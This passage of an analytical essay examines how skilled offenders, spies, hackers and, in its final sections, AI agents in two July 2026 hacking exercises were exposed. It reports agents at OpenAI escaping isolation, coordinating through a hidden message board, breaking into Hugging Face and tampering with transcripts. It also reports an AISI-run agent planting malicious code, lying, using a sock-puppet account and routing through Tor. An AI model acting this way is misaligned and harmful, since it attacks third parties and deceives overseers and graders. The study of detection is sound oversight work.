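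The groups were also poorly matched. The high-IQ group included prisoners and the comparison group did not, which would raise the high-IQ group's arrest and conviction rates and hide part of any advantage it had in avoiding them. Oleson had to infer some IQ scores from information such as education and occupation. Since the comparison group was also well above average in IQ, the survey provides little evidence of how high-IQ offenders differ from typical ones. Oleson describes his results as preliminary.

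### Self-control and planning

The best evidence on careful offenders comes from studies that began before their participants had committed any crimes. *Childhood predictors of successful self-reported delinquents* (2023) used data from the Cambridge Study in Delinquent Development, which has followed 411 London boys, most born in 1953, from the age of 8. The boys reported whether they had committed burglary, vehicle theft, theft from vehicles, shoplifting or vandalism between the ages of 10 and 18. Of the 246 offenders in the comparison, 126 (51%) had no conviction by the age of 26.

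The most important predictors of escape were committing fewer offences and less serious ones. Doing well at school, low risk-taking in childhood, and having parents who had no convictions and stayed together also independently predicted it. The researchers measured risk-taking in childhood, so an arrest can't have caused the difference in risk-taking, whereas it could have caused the differences found in the brain studies.

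Some of these predictors probably had little to do with skill. A boy whose parents have no convictions may attract less police attention, or his parents may persuade an officer to let him off with a warning. Low risk-taking is more relevant, but it is unclear whether cautious boys hid evidence or ran away sooner. The five crimes also required little planning.

#### Repeat offenders who escape

The same paper reviews a study of 506 boys in Pittsburgh. Between the ages of 13 and 24, they reported 22,341 offences and had 1,136 convictions, about one for every 20 offences. Of the boys who reported one to four offences, 38% had a conviction, compared with just over 72% of those who reported 23 or more.

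These numbers allow a rough check on the formula for repeated acts. If every boy in the lower group had committed four offences, a 38% chance of conviction would mean a risk of about 11% per offence. At that risk, about 94% of boys who committed 23 offences should have been convicted, well above the actual figure. If the boys in the lower group had committed fewer than four offences each, the gap would be wider.

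We would expect this if some frequent offenders ran a much lower risk each time than others, as in the earlier examples of skilled thieves. But the infrequent offenders may have forgotten or concealed some of their crimes, which would make their risk per offence look too high. And the frequent offenders who escaped may have specialised in trivial thefts that nobody bothered to prosecute.

Differences in enforcement also matter. In Pittsburgh, 62% of the African American boys who reported offences had a conviction, compared with 42% of the White boys. In a similar study in Seattle, the probability of a charge ranged from 27% to 58% for people who reported violent offences and from 3% to 6% for those who reported drug offences. A drug user can avoid a charge without being more careful than a violent offender, because there is usually no victim to call the police.

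#### Planning

Evidence about planning comes mostly from people in prison. Chaiken and Chaiken (1985), whose work the Cambridge paper also reviews, surveyed more than 11,000 male prisoners in California, Michigan and Texas. They identified "high-rate winners", men who had few arrests despite having committed more crimes than 70% of the other inmates who committed the same kinds of crime. These men planned their crimes more carefully, worked with partners more often and were less likely to use heroin. A study of 124 convicted French-Canadian men similarly found that those who avoided drugs and violence were better at avoiding punishment in their thirties.

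These offenders had done well for a time, but all had eventually been convicted, so the studies can't show how the most careful offenders behave. Prisoners may also remember their successful crimes as better planned than they were. The link with drugs is plausible because heroin leaves visible signs on a user and makes it harder to wait for a safe opportunity.

The criminologist Eric Beauregard and his colleagues have studied the steps that sexual offenders and murderers take to avoid leaving evidence, which they call forensic awareness. They used interviews with prisoners and police files on both solved and unsolved murders. Including unsolved cases is much better than studying prisoners alone, but the files leave out killings that the police didn't recognise as murders, such as those where the killer hid the body so well that the police treated the victim as a missing person. Investigators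 also know more about what the killer did in solved cases, because they can question him. Both problems could make precautions look less effective than they are.

Low risk-taking has the best support among the traits that might help offenders escape. However, the London evidence covers only minor and moderately serious crime by young people, and Gibbels and colleagues found no difference in impulsiveness between convicted and unconvicted men. The evidence that intelligence helps is moderate at most, because the results conflict and the advantage may come partly from lenient treatment. Planning very probably helps, but the direct evidence comes from planners who ended up in prison. Callousness has no demonstrated benefit by itself, although researchers have tested it much less than its reputation would suggest. None of these studies measured how much care lowers the risk of detection for a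 given crime, so the gap between 60% and 5% in the earlier hypothetical example remains an assumption.

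## How skilled spies and hackers were exposed

Small mistakes have exposed some trained, patient spies and hackers, and these cases are the best evidence that even careful wrongdoers give themselves away. One attacker spent more than two years working towards secret access to Linux servers around the world. An engineer discovered the attack because logging in took half a second too long.

### The XZ Utils backdoor

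XZ Utils is a free set of file compression tools that many versions of the Linux operating system depend on. Its maintainer, Lasse Collin, ran it as an unpaid hobby. In *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024), the programmer Russ Cox reconstructed how someone using the name Jia Tan gained Collin's trust and took over much of his work.

Jia Tan sent the project a harmless first improvement in October 2021 and kept sending useful ones. From April 2022, people calling themselves Jigar Kumar and Dennis Ens complained on the project's mailing list about slow progress and urged Collin to hand the project over to someone else. Collin replied that he had long-term mental health problems and that Jia Tan might have a bigger role in future. By the end of 2022, Jia Tan could change the code directly. In March 2023, Jia Tan published their first release and arranged to receive the bug reports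 from a Google service that automatically tests open-source software. Many of the complainers' email addresses appear nowhere else online, even in data stolen from hacked websites, and Cox thinks they were probably fakes.

In February 2024 Jia Tan added a backdoor, a hidden way into computers that run the software. Most of it was inside files that looked like samples for testing the compression tools, so reviewers had little reason to examine them. Another piece, which was in the packaged download but not in the public code, installed the backdoor when a Linux distributor built the software. On several popular versions of Linux, the program that handles remote logins loads part of XZ Utils, so the backdoor would have let the attacker run any command on those systems without logging in.

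Andres Freund, a database developer, noticed that remote logins were using too much processor time on a test version of Debian Linux. Freund (2024) reported in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* that the time for a failed login had risen from 0.3 to 0.8 seconds. He had also seen errors from Valgrind, a tool that checks how programs use memory. He traced the delay to the compression library liblzma, where the backdoor was slowly searching through tables of function names. Freund stressed that he was not a security researcher. He published his warning on 29 March 2024, five weeks after the first infected release.

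#### The error and the engineer

The attacker's error was writing a slow search. A more skilled or less hurried programmer could have written a faster one, which would have removed the delay. The attacker had been careful in other ways. For example, the backdoor stayed inactive when it detected certain debugging tools, which made it harder to study.

The error exposed the attack only because Freund pursued it. Valgrind errors had appeared on Red Hat's versions of Linux on 4 March, more than three weeks before his warning. Jia Tan responded with a misleading fix and, on 9 March, a corrected backdoor. Nobody realised what had caused the errors. Xygeni's *XZ Backdoor Attack* reports that Freund called his discovery accidental and said it took many coincidences.

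How lucky the discovery was depends on how many other people might have made it. Suppose 1,000 engineers were using the infected test versions, and each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of tracing the delay to its source during those weeks. The chance that at least one of them would trace it is then 63%. If each had a 1 in 10,000 chance, that falls to less than 10%. Nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth. Many more people would have experienced the delay once the software reached ordinary users, but by then the attacker would have had access to many more computers and might have fixed the delay.

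The attacker may also have been in a hurry. On 29 February, a developer proposed a change to another part of Linux that would apparently have defeated the attack by stopping the login program from loading the compression library. Cox mentions a suggestion that the attacker knew this change was coming and sped up. If so, some of the carelessness came from a deadline that another attacker might not face. The change could also have made the backdoor useless without anyone learning it existed.

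The XZ case clearly belongs in the narrow count of self-exposure, because Freund was not looking for wrongdoing and found the backdoor only because of a side effect. The slip exposed the code but did not reveal who wrote it. Jia Tan left other small inconsistencies, such as one change signed "Jia Cheong Tan", but these drew attention only after Freund's warning.

### Ross Ulbricht and Silk Road

Silk Road was an online market, mainly for illegal drugs, that opened in early 2011. It used the Tor network, which hides the location of a website and its visitors. Ross Ulbricht founded the market and ran it under the pseudonym "Dread Pirate Roberts".

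In January 2011, someone with the username "altoid" mentioned the new Silk Road market on two internet forums, apparently to attract customers. That October, altoid advertised for a computer expert on a Bitcoin forum and asked applicants to write to an email address that contained Ulbricht's full name. Gary Alford, a US tax investigator, found these posts in 2013 by searching online for the earliest mentions of Silk Road. The FBI arrested Ulbricht in October of that year.

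Ulbricht belongs in the broad count but not the narrow one. His advertisement had been public for more than a year and a half, but readers saw no significance in it until an investigator went looking for the market's origins. Investigators might also have caught him without it, since the FBI had separately located the market's server.

Ulbricht's mistake was harder to correct than Jia Tan's. A programmer can replace slow code in the next release, but other people may have copied or archived an old forum post. Ulbricht made his mistake when Silk Road was less than a year old, and he could not undo it by being more careful later.

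### Ames and Hanssen

Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, sold secrets to Moscow from 1985 until his arrest in 1994. He betrayed numerous CIA and FBI sources, most of whom were executed, according to ClearanceJobs' *Lessons from Aldrich Ames Top 5 Takeaways from His Espionage for Russia* (2022). The sudden loss of so many sources was the first sign of a traitor. It happened because Moscow chose to arrest them quickly, and Ames could do little about that once he had handed over their names.

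*Cold War Spies* (Taylor and Snow, 1997) describes the slow search for Ames, a spy inside the CIA. The FBI was looking for a spy there by 1987, dropped the investigation in 1989 and resumed it in 1991. It identified Ames in March 1993 and took almost another year to gather enough evidence for a trial. In 1989, Ames paid $540,000 in cash for a house, although his salary was about $62,000. A colleague reported his new wealth that year, but the CIA was slow to check his story that the money came from his wife's family. He also passed lie-detector tests in 1986 and 1991. Investigators eventually found that he had made large bank deposits soon after meetings with a Soviet diplomat.

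Ames's spending, like Madoff's implausible returns, was visible for years before anyone acted on it. According to *Congressional Report, Tuesday, November 1* (1994), the Senate Intelligence Committee blamed the delay on "gross negligence" in the CIA's operations directorate.

Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent, spied for Moscow in three separate periods between 1979 and 2001. He was more careful than Ames, spending less conspicuously, avoiding meetings with the Russian officers who paid him and never telling them his name. The FBI missed several warnings about him too. In 1990 his brother-in-law, also an FBI agent, told a supervisor that Hanssen had unexplained cash at home. In 1993 Hanssen broke into a colleague's computer, and his superiors accepted his explanation that he was demonstrating a security weakness. For years the FBI's main suspect was Brian Kelley, an innocent CIA officer.

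In 2000 the FBI paid a former Russian intelligence officer about $7 million for material from Moscow's file on the spy Robert Hanssen. The file didn't name him, but it included a recording of him on the phone and a plastic bag he had used to wrap documents. Colleagues recognised his voice, and the bag had his fingerprints on it. The FBI arrested him in February 2001, a few months before he was due to retire.

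Both men belong in the broad count, because investigators might not have identified Ames without his spending and deposits, or Hanssen without his voice and fingerprints. They don't belong in the narrow count, because each error became useful only after years of searching. The evidence of Hanssen's errors was also in Moscow, and if nobody there had been willing to sell the file, he might have retired without the FBI identifying him.

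### How long known spies lasted

Taylor and Snow studied 139 Americans charged with spying and were "amazed at the poor level of tradecraft", meaning the practical skills of spying. One man threw a package of secret documents over the wall of the Soviet embassy with a note asking for money. The Soviets thought it was a bomb and called the fire department, which collected the documents. Another man told a stranger in a bar that he wanted to sell secrets to the Soviets, and the stranger was an off-duty policeman. Both cases fit the narrow count.

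A more common mistake was to telephone or walk into the Soviet embassy to offer secrets, as at least 16 of the 139 spies had done since 1976. This led to their discovery only because the FBI was watching. It intercepted their approaches, bought what they offered and arrested them. Without that surveillance, they might have spied for years. Taylor and Snow also worried that a capable spy with good tradecraft might be very hard to catch.

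The US Defense Department has kept a database of American espionage cases since the 1980s. In *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015*, Herbig (2017) analysed 209 people, grouped by when they began spying.

| How long the spying lasted | Began 1947–1979 | Began 1980–1989 | Began 1990–2015 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intercepted before passing any information | 9% | 39% | 28% | 26% |
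| Less than 1 year | 20% | 13% | 21% | 18% |
| 1 to 4.9 years | 34% | 22% | 33% | 29% |
| 5 years or more | 37% | 26% | 18% | 27% |
| Number of people | 68 | 74 | 67 | 209 |

About a quarter of known spies therefore failed at the start, and another quarter lasted at least five years. *Americans Who Spied Against Their Country Since World War II* (Wood and Wiskoff, 1992), an earlier edition of the study, found that spies intercepted at their first attempt were younger and more often junior soldiers or sailors. Those who passed information were generally better educated and more likely to be civilians. *Espionage by the Numbers* (Fischer), which used a later version of the same database with 148 cases, found that the authorities caught almost 40% of volunteers in the act, compared with 7% of recruited spies. A volunteer has to approach a foreign government, often through an embassy that the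 FBI is watching, whereas a recruited spy already has a contact.

Herbig calls the decline in long careers, from 37% to 18%, heartening for counter-intelligence. Part of the decline probably comes from how the study groups its cases. Someone who began spying in 2012 could not have lasted five years by 2015, and a spy who began in 2000 and was still undetected in 2015 isn't in the database.

For example, suppose two people start spying at the beginning of every year, and the authorities catch one after exactly a year and the other after exactly ten. Eventually half of all caught spies will have had long careers. But a researcher who counts at the end of 2015 will find that, of the people who began in 1990 or later, 25 were caught after a year and only 16 after ten. Long careers will make up 39% of the cases instead of 50%, even though neither the spies nor the authorities have changed. The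 fall in Herbig's figures is larger than this, so better detection may explain some of it. Traditional spying for a foreign government also fell from about 95% of the cases that began before 1990 to 78% of the later ones, which include more leaks and export violations.

### What exposed them

The Defense Department study is much less informative about how the authorities discovered each spy. Its researchers collected these details where they could, but the 2017 edition has no table that sorts the cases by how the spies were discovered. Herbig notes that public sources are often deliberately vague about counter-intelligence.

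The most useful figure comes from *Treason 101*, a US government training page, which attributes about half of the arrests of American spies with security clearances to defectors, agents or friends inside the foreign intelligence service they worked for. It lists three other ways spies are caught, which are their own mistakes, routine monitoring, and tips from friends or spouses, but doesn't give a share for each. The share caught by their own mistakes therefore can't be much more than half, and it is probably far lower, because monitoring and tips explain many of the remaining arrests. John Walker, for example, sold US Navy secrets for nearly 20 years until his former wife reported him.

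The broad count could be higher. A source inside a foreign service may know the spy's name, and then the spy's carefulness makes no difference. But the source may have only fragments, as in Hanssen's case, and then identifying the spy depends on what traces the spy left.

*Treason 101* aims to dissuade government employees from spying as well as to describe the evidence. It tells them that even a clever spy has no protection against a source on the other side. That is true when such a source exists, but those cases are also the most likely to end in an arrest.

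Background checks exposed few spies. Herbig and Wiskoff (2002), in *Espionage Against the United States by American Citizens 1947-2001*, found that at least six people underwent security screening while spying and kept their clearances. Some colleagues helped to expose a spy by reporting worrying behaviour, while others were reluctant to report it, which let the spying continue.

### Who first notices a computer intrusion

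Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, publishes annual figures on how its clients discover break-ins to their computer systems. According to its *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), organisations found the first evidence themselves in 52% of the cases Mandiant investigated in 2025, heard from the attackers in 14%, and heard from another outsider in 34%.

Most of those attackers probably wanted money. In cases involving ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays, attackers announced themselves 44% of the time. They send ransom demands on purpose, when secrecy is no longer useful, so counting the demands as slips or confessions would be misleading. Excluding these announcements, victims discovered about 60% of the intrusions themselves and outsiders reported 40%. The figures don't separate automatic alerts from cases where an employee happened to notice something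 odd, so they can't be used for a narrow count.

The median intrusion lasted 14 days before discovery, up from 11 the year before. The median was 9 days when the victim noticed first and 25 when an outsider did. It was 122 days both for espionage and for cases involving North Koreans who had obtained remote IT jobs under false identities. Intrusions using BRICKSTORM, an espionage backdoor, lasted an average of 393 days.

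An intruder who stays that long may outlast the evidence of how they got in. Kutscher (2026) points out in *M-Trends 2026* that many organisations keep activity logs for only 90 days. The record of an obvious mistake made on the first day could be gone before anyone began to investigate. Some attackers also delete logs themselves.

Mandiant sells intrusion investigations and advice on preventing intrusions, so it has a commercial interest in the subject. Its sample is a more serious problem, because it includes only organisations that learned of a break-in and called for help. That leaves out small intrusions that a company's own staff dealt with, which probably makes discovery look slower than it is. It also leaves out intrusions that nobody has noticed, which makes discovery look faster than it is.

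### Spies whom nobody caught

Comparing old and new editions of the Defense Department study gives a rough idea of how many spies a list can miss. Wood and Wiskoff's early edition listed 117 cases from 1945 to 1990. By 2015 the database included 142 people who had begun spying between 1947 and 1989. If the later edition kept the earlier cases, at least 25 of the 142, or 18%, were missing from the first list. Capture-recapture, the method economists have used on cartels, is little help with spies because a convicted spy rarely gets a second chance to spy.

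Ames and Hanssen were already spying when Wood and Wiskoff compiled their data, but both were missing from it. Some of the other people added later may have been left out because they had been caught but their cases were not yet public, or because their offences fell outside the original definition. The 18% also includes only people who came to light by 2015, so we can't tell from it how many of their contemporaries never did.

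An opponent's secret records can be a more independent check. During and after the Second World War, US codebreakers collected Soviet intelligence cables and gradually decoded parts of them. The project, called Venona, remained secret until 1995. Herbig and Wiskoff report that the cables contain codenames for about 350 Americans who cooperated with Soviet intelligence. This is the closest thing in espionage to a total that includes undetected spies, comparable to Wald's knowledge of how many planes had set out.

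Only 12 Americans were convicted of espionage in the 1950s, according to Wood and Wiskoff. The detection rate can't be calculated by dividing 12 by 350 (about 3%), because the authorities knew about many more of the 350 than they prosecuted. Their information came partly from defectors and partly from Venona itself, which they could not reveal in court. Some of the 12 may also have had no connection with the wartime networks.

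The unsolved codenames are better evidence. The historians John Earl Haynes and Harvey Klehr found that only about half of the codenames had been matched to real people. This suggests that roughly half of the Americans in the cables escaped identification, even though investigators had decades to study the Soviet messages. The true share could be higher, because the codebreakers read only some of the cables and other agents may never have appeared in them. It could be lower if some codenames referred to people who did not know they were helping Soviet intelligence, or if one person had two codenames.

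This figure may not apply to later spies. In the 1930s and 1940s, Soviet intelligence recruited groups of Americans with shared political beliefs, and the US government was not looking very hard for them. Later spies more often worked alone and for money, and faced much closer surveillance.

Researchers have no equivalent of the Venona cables for hidden software backdoors. Cox describes the XZ attack as apparently the first serious known attack of its kind on widely used open-source software. It was discovered by accident, and nobody can estimate from this one known case how many similar backdoors are still in use.

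## Two AI incidents of July 2026 and how they were noticed

In July 2026, AI agents attacked real companies and people during two separate hacking exercises. OpenAI ran one, and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, ran the other. Both later published what their staff had noticed, including warning signs that had not led them to stop the agents. Such accounts are rare for human offenders. For example, nobody knows how many engineers had noticed and dismissed slow logins before Freund noticed them.

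Each signal below counts as self-exposure, monitoring or detection by an outsider, meaning someone outside the organisation that ran the exercise. The last category covers anything an outsider noticed, even through their own monitoring.

### OpenAI and Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can break into software. Each agent was supposed to work in isolation, without direct access to the internet. The agents could fetch software through an internal service called Artifactory, and agents found ways to use it to leave each other messages and reach the internet. From 11 to 13 July, they broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, looking for anything that would help them pass the test.

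In a technical report published on 26 August, OpenAI described signals going back to May.

| Date | Signal | Who noticed | Code | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents' message board and forbidden internet access | An internal team | Unclear | No effect on later decisions by incident leaders |
| 27 June | Scan of the internal network | Security tool | Monitoring | Staff let the run continue |
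| 4–5 July | Outage caused by agents' traffic | Staff restoring the service | Self-exposure | Repairs, then tests resumed on 7 July |
| 11–16 July | Break-in at Hugging Face | Hugging Face | Outsider | Containment and public disclosure |
| 19 July | Unusual use of access rights | Security tool | Monitoring | OpenAI stopped the test |
| 20 July | Stolen credentials that Hugging Face had already replaced | Staff of both companies | Outsider | OpenAI linked its agents to the break-in |

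#### Before the break-in

On 12 May an agent left a plain-text note in Artifactory asking whether any other agent had a missing file. Other agents found such notes and began writing their own. By 26 May agents were using Artifactory to reach the internet, and around that time an internal team saw an agent using the message board and also noticed instances of forbidden internet access. OpenAI doesn't explain how the team noticed this, so the case could count as monitoring, if the team was checking transcripts for misbehaviour, or as self-exposure, if it came across the activity during other work.

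On 26 June agents gained administrator rights over Artifactory. The next day a security tool warned that something was scanning OpenAI's research network. Responders traced the scan to ExploitGym and found that agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a route to other parts of the network. On-call staff advised that the run could continue.

ExploitGym tasks require agents to hack, so a network scan can look like normal work. If only one such alert in a hundred is serious, staff who dismiss them all will be right 99% of the time. OpenAI hasn't published how many similar alerts its staff dismissed in those weeks, so we can't judge how much this one should have stood out. But the responders had also learned that supposedly isolated agents were communicating with each other, which the hacking tasks don't explain.

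Late on 4 July, the agents' traffic overwhelmed Artifactory and took it down. While restoring it, responders found an unauthorised user account and other signs that someone had taken control of the service. This is the incident's clearest case of self-exposure, because the outage was an unintended side effect that gave staff a reason to look at Artifactory even if they didn't suspect wrongdoing. OpenAI also mentions an alert on 5 July but doesn't specify whether it concerned the outage or security. If it was a security alert that would have come without the outage, the outage contributed less to the discovery.

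OpenAI noticed this part of the activity nine days after the agents gained administrator rights. Mandiant's median for intrusions that victims notice themselves is also nine days, so OpenAI was not unusually slow.

The 5 July response dealt with the damaged service but not with the agents' behaviour. Staff removed the shared credentials, blocked the weakness the agents had used and rebuilt Artifactory, which also cleared the message board. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. On 8 July agents reached the internet again and set up a new message board. The leaders of the response had not known about the old board or understood why it mattered, although one group of colleagues had seen it in May and another had identified it on 27 June.

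#### The break-in and the link to OpenAI

Hugging Face noticed the break-in through its own monitoring, which uses a language model to pick out real threats from many security signals. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday 16 July, dates the detection to earlier that week, after the intruders had moved through its systems over a weekend. Hugging Face later changed its alerts to page someone within minutes on any day, which suggests the weekend had slowed its response.

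Hugging Face could tell that AI agents had carried out the attack, but not which model they used or who was running them. The discovery of the XZ backdoor also didn't reveal who was behind it. Hugging Face reported the incident to the police. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data.

The alert on 19 July was about a different attack, on OpenAI's own research systems. It came at 12:03 UTC, and OpenAI began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool. An attacker that could disable those sensors might have made later alerts less likely.

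On 20 July responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service. They asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials and learned that it had already replaced two of them because of the break-in. Hugging Face had also found the address of OpenAI's Artifactory service during its investigation.

The link belongs in the broad count of self-exposure but not the narrow one. It depended on traces that more careful agents might not have left, but investigators at both companies had to be searching already. If the agents had left OpenAI's systems alone after 13 July, the 19 July alert might never have happened. Hugging Face might still have traced the attack through the Artifactory address, but probably later.

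### OpenAI's first account

On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced its involvement and described how its models had got into Hugging Face's servers. It wrote that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally", and it credited Hugging Face with detecting and stopping the activity on Hugging Face's own systems. In the announcement, OpenAI didn't say when it discovered the activity or mention any earlier signal.

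According to the August report, OpenAI's internal alert came six days after its models' attack on Hugging Face had ended, concerned other activity and gave no sign of a connection to the attack. Anyone who classified the case from the first announcement would probably have thought that OpenAI had caught the attack, and counted the case as a success for its monitoring.

At first journalists had little information with which to correct this, and Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) relied on what the two companies had disclosed. A week later Fortune (2026) contrasted a 23-page report on the break-in with OpenAI's update of seven bullet points, and described pressure on OpenAI to publish more. The Decoder pointed out that at least a week had passed between the first problematic behaviour and OpenAI's realisation that its models were responsible, by which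 time Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI. The gap was in fact 55 days, because agents had first reached the internet through Artifactory on 26 May.

OpenAI gave more detail at the Black Hat security conference in early August. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reconstructs the events from a video of the talk. Its timeline includes the message board and the outage, but omits the internal team's observation in May and the alert on 27 June. Those two missed warnings seem to have become public only with the August report, in which OpenAI conceded that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. But the report's closing table of events omits the 27 June alert, as does the timeline in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary published the same day.

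OpenAI had called its July findings preliminary, and it chose to publish the missed warnings. Few employers in ACFE's fraud survey would have done the same. Still, the first account made OpenAI's detection look better than it was, and many smaller incidents never get a second one.

### How openly the agents acted

OpenAI invited two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to spend six days at its offices studying the agents' behaviour. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents used the new message board between 8 and 13 July. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

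These numbers are a severe test of the idea that many small risks of exposure add up. If each message had independently carried a 1 in 23,000 chance of alerting someone at OpenAI, the chance of at least one alert would have been about 95%. But the risks weren't independent, because nobody was watching the place where agents left the messages. When responders looked on 20 July, they disabled 311 Artifactory repositories that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created.

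The number of participants didn't do much to expose the attack either, contrary to what Grimes's model of conspiracies would suggest. None of the signals OpenAI describes was a report from an agent, although some agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was probably unauthorised. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined in. About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of a single research model, so if one copy tended to go along with the group, the others probably did too.

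The agents did try to conceal some of their actions, but mainly from the software they expected to mark their work, which they believed would read their transcripts and fail them for cheating. At least a fifth of the agents in the sample showed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. In 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, Wijk and colleagues found that agents had disguised some of their commands, so that the transcript showed a false command or result. All the disguises the researchers found were small and obvious tests. They warn that more sophisticated ones would have been harder to detect, so the true number may be higher.

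In its own report, OpenAI found that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate records of tool use had affected the logs seen by its graders or monitors. This is hard to reconcile with the 96 transcripts. OpenAI may have been referring to training rather than the July runs, or it may regard a log as intact if it accurately records a false result. The difference matters because investigators who later search the transcripts need to know whether the commands in them are the ones that ran.

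Neither investigation found much evidence that the agents were trying to deceive human reviewers, so we can learn little from the incident about how often an AI trying to hide from its overseers would make revealing mistakes. The incident does show that agents can leave a great deal of evidence in the open and still go nearly eight weeks without being stopped.

The agents might have given researchers another warning sign if they had not been mistaken about how their answers would be checked. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a short summary of the joint findings, reports that within four hours, agents had worked out a universal way to cheat on ExploitGym. They thought the marking software would reject answers obtained this way, but OpenAI had never switched on that check. The test has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI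 model had ever solved. If the agents had submitted their answers, a sudden run of solutions to those 198 tasks might have made researchers suspicious.

The outside investigators' agreed scope excluded OpenAI's detection and safeguards. They had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, because many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the short pieces of text that models process). Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, and Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that it had misled them.

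### From a visible error to a response

A visible error leads to a useful discovery only if someone sees it, understands it and acts on it. The chance of all three is

s × u × a

where s is the chance that someone sees the error, u is the chance that a person who sees it understands what it means, and a is the chance that a person who understands it acts. If each is 70%, a visible error leads to action only about 34% of the time.

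At that rate, three independent errors would give a 72% chance of at least one effective response. The calculation treats each signal as a separate chance to respond, but people can also do better by combining signals. A network scan by an agent in a hacking test is ambiguous, but it is much less so if agents that should be isolated were seen exchanging messages and reaching the internet a month earlier. At OpenAI, different people knew different parts of this, and the leaders who had to decide what to do on 5 July lacked some of the information.

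Catching more errors would therefore have been only a partial remedy. On 27 June the security tool worked and the responders even identified the message board, but the decision that followed was wrong. OpenAI has since changed the default for severe alerts, and now expects the staff on call to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. Under that rule, an ambiguous scan would be a reason to stop, but only if the system ranked it as severe.

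OpenAI has also extended its monitoring of models' written reasoning to training and testing. Previously, it had mainly monitored its staff's use of coding agents. It estimates that the present system would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is plausible, since the agents discussed their plans openly, but OpenAI tuned some of its monitoring methods on the behaviour found in this incident, so the estimate is weaker evidence of how the system would handle a new kind of attack. The security team would also have had to decide that the page justified stopping a test whose purpose was hacking.

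### The UK AI Security Institute

AISI's incident began on 25 July, four days after OpenAI's announcement. AISI was comparing two simulated computer networks on which agents practise hacking, and had run seven models a total of 122 times. It had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters, so the agents could reach the outside world without escaping from anything.

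AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in 1 of its 35 runs (3%). The 19 actions were not independent, because most came from one agent's sustained effort.

#### The malicious code

In the most serious run, the Mythos 5 agent mistook a real software project for part of the exercise. It proposed a change to the project on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, and hid malicious code in the proposal. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) reports that Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old student at the University of Texas at Dallas, spotted the code and warned the project's maintainer.

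The agent responded by editing its proposal to look harmless and denying that anything was wrong. It later claimed to have left the malicious code in by accident after private testing. It then used a second account it had created to defend the first. According to a diagram of the agent's reasoning in AISI's technical report (reproduced in Willison, 2026), it planned to post the second account's comment a few minutes after its own rebuttal so that the support would look independent.

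Demir didn't know he was arguing with an AI, and he told Reuters that the replies had made him doubt his own conclusion. He then ran the code in an isolated environment, used Claude to help evaluate it and confirmed that it was malicious. The agent briefly gained access to that environment during the test. The maintainer rejected the proposal.

Demir and the maintainer were outsiders, and their discovery doesn't belong in the narrow count, because they were examining code that someone had asked the project to accept. It probably belongs in the broad count, because the attempt was clumsy. Unlike the XZ attacker, this agent used a new account and put the malicious code in a proposal that anyone could read. A more patient attacker might well have got past the same two people.

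Their vigilance protected the project but couldn't stop the agent. They didn't know that AISI was running it, and AISI had no monitoring designed to follow the evaluation in real time. GitHub also suspended one of the agent's accounts after it created malicious repositories, and the agent appealed. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, attributes Mythos 5's failure to complete the exercise in these runs to human vigilance, the platforms' defences and a shortage of tokens. The token limit only restricts how long an agent can keep working, and another tester might set it much higher.

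#### The alert

AISI learned of the incident separately. On the morning of 28 July, its general security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, the network that Silk Road had used to hide its location. The agent was using Tor to get around restrictions on GitHub. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, found the malicious proposal and stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert.

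Monitoring caught the agent, and this incident also belongs in the broad count. AISI had allowed internet access, so an ordinary connection to GitHub would have looked normal. The agent stood out because it used a tool that people often use to avoid attention. If it had found another way around GitHub's restrictions, it might have continued until the run ended.

AISI reacted much faster than OpenAI, perhaps partly because OpenAI's disclosure a week earlier had shown what such an alert could mean. AISI also had a clearer signal, since Tor traffic is harder to explain as part of a test than a network scan is. Even so, three days had passed since the unsanctioned activity began.

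The alert led staff to one run. They then searched the transcripts of all 122 runs with software and by hand, and this search seems to have uncovered the unsanctioned actions in the other nine. Most of the affected runs might therefore have remained unknown if one agent hadn't used Tor. One agent had also left public messages on GitHub offering to work with others on the same exercise, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them before AISI found them. Similarly, agents running on a different model at OpenAI had used key material left over from the earlier attacks to regain administrator access on 19 July.

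#### Earlier warnings and the October follow-up

AISI had its own warning four days before the incident began. On 21 July, it published a post reporting cheating in all of its evaluations of hacking ability. Cheating on a test is much less serious than attacking a stranger's software, but it was evidence that agents were looking for routes their testers hadn't intended. AISI later admitted that it had been too slow to reconsider whether open internet access was still an acceptable risk as models improved.

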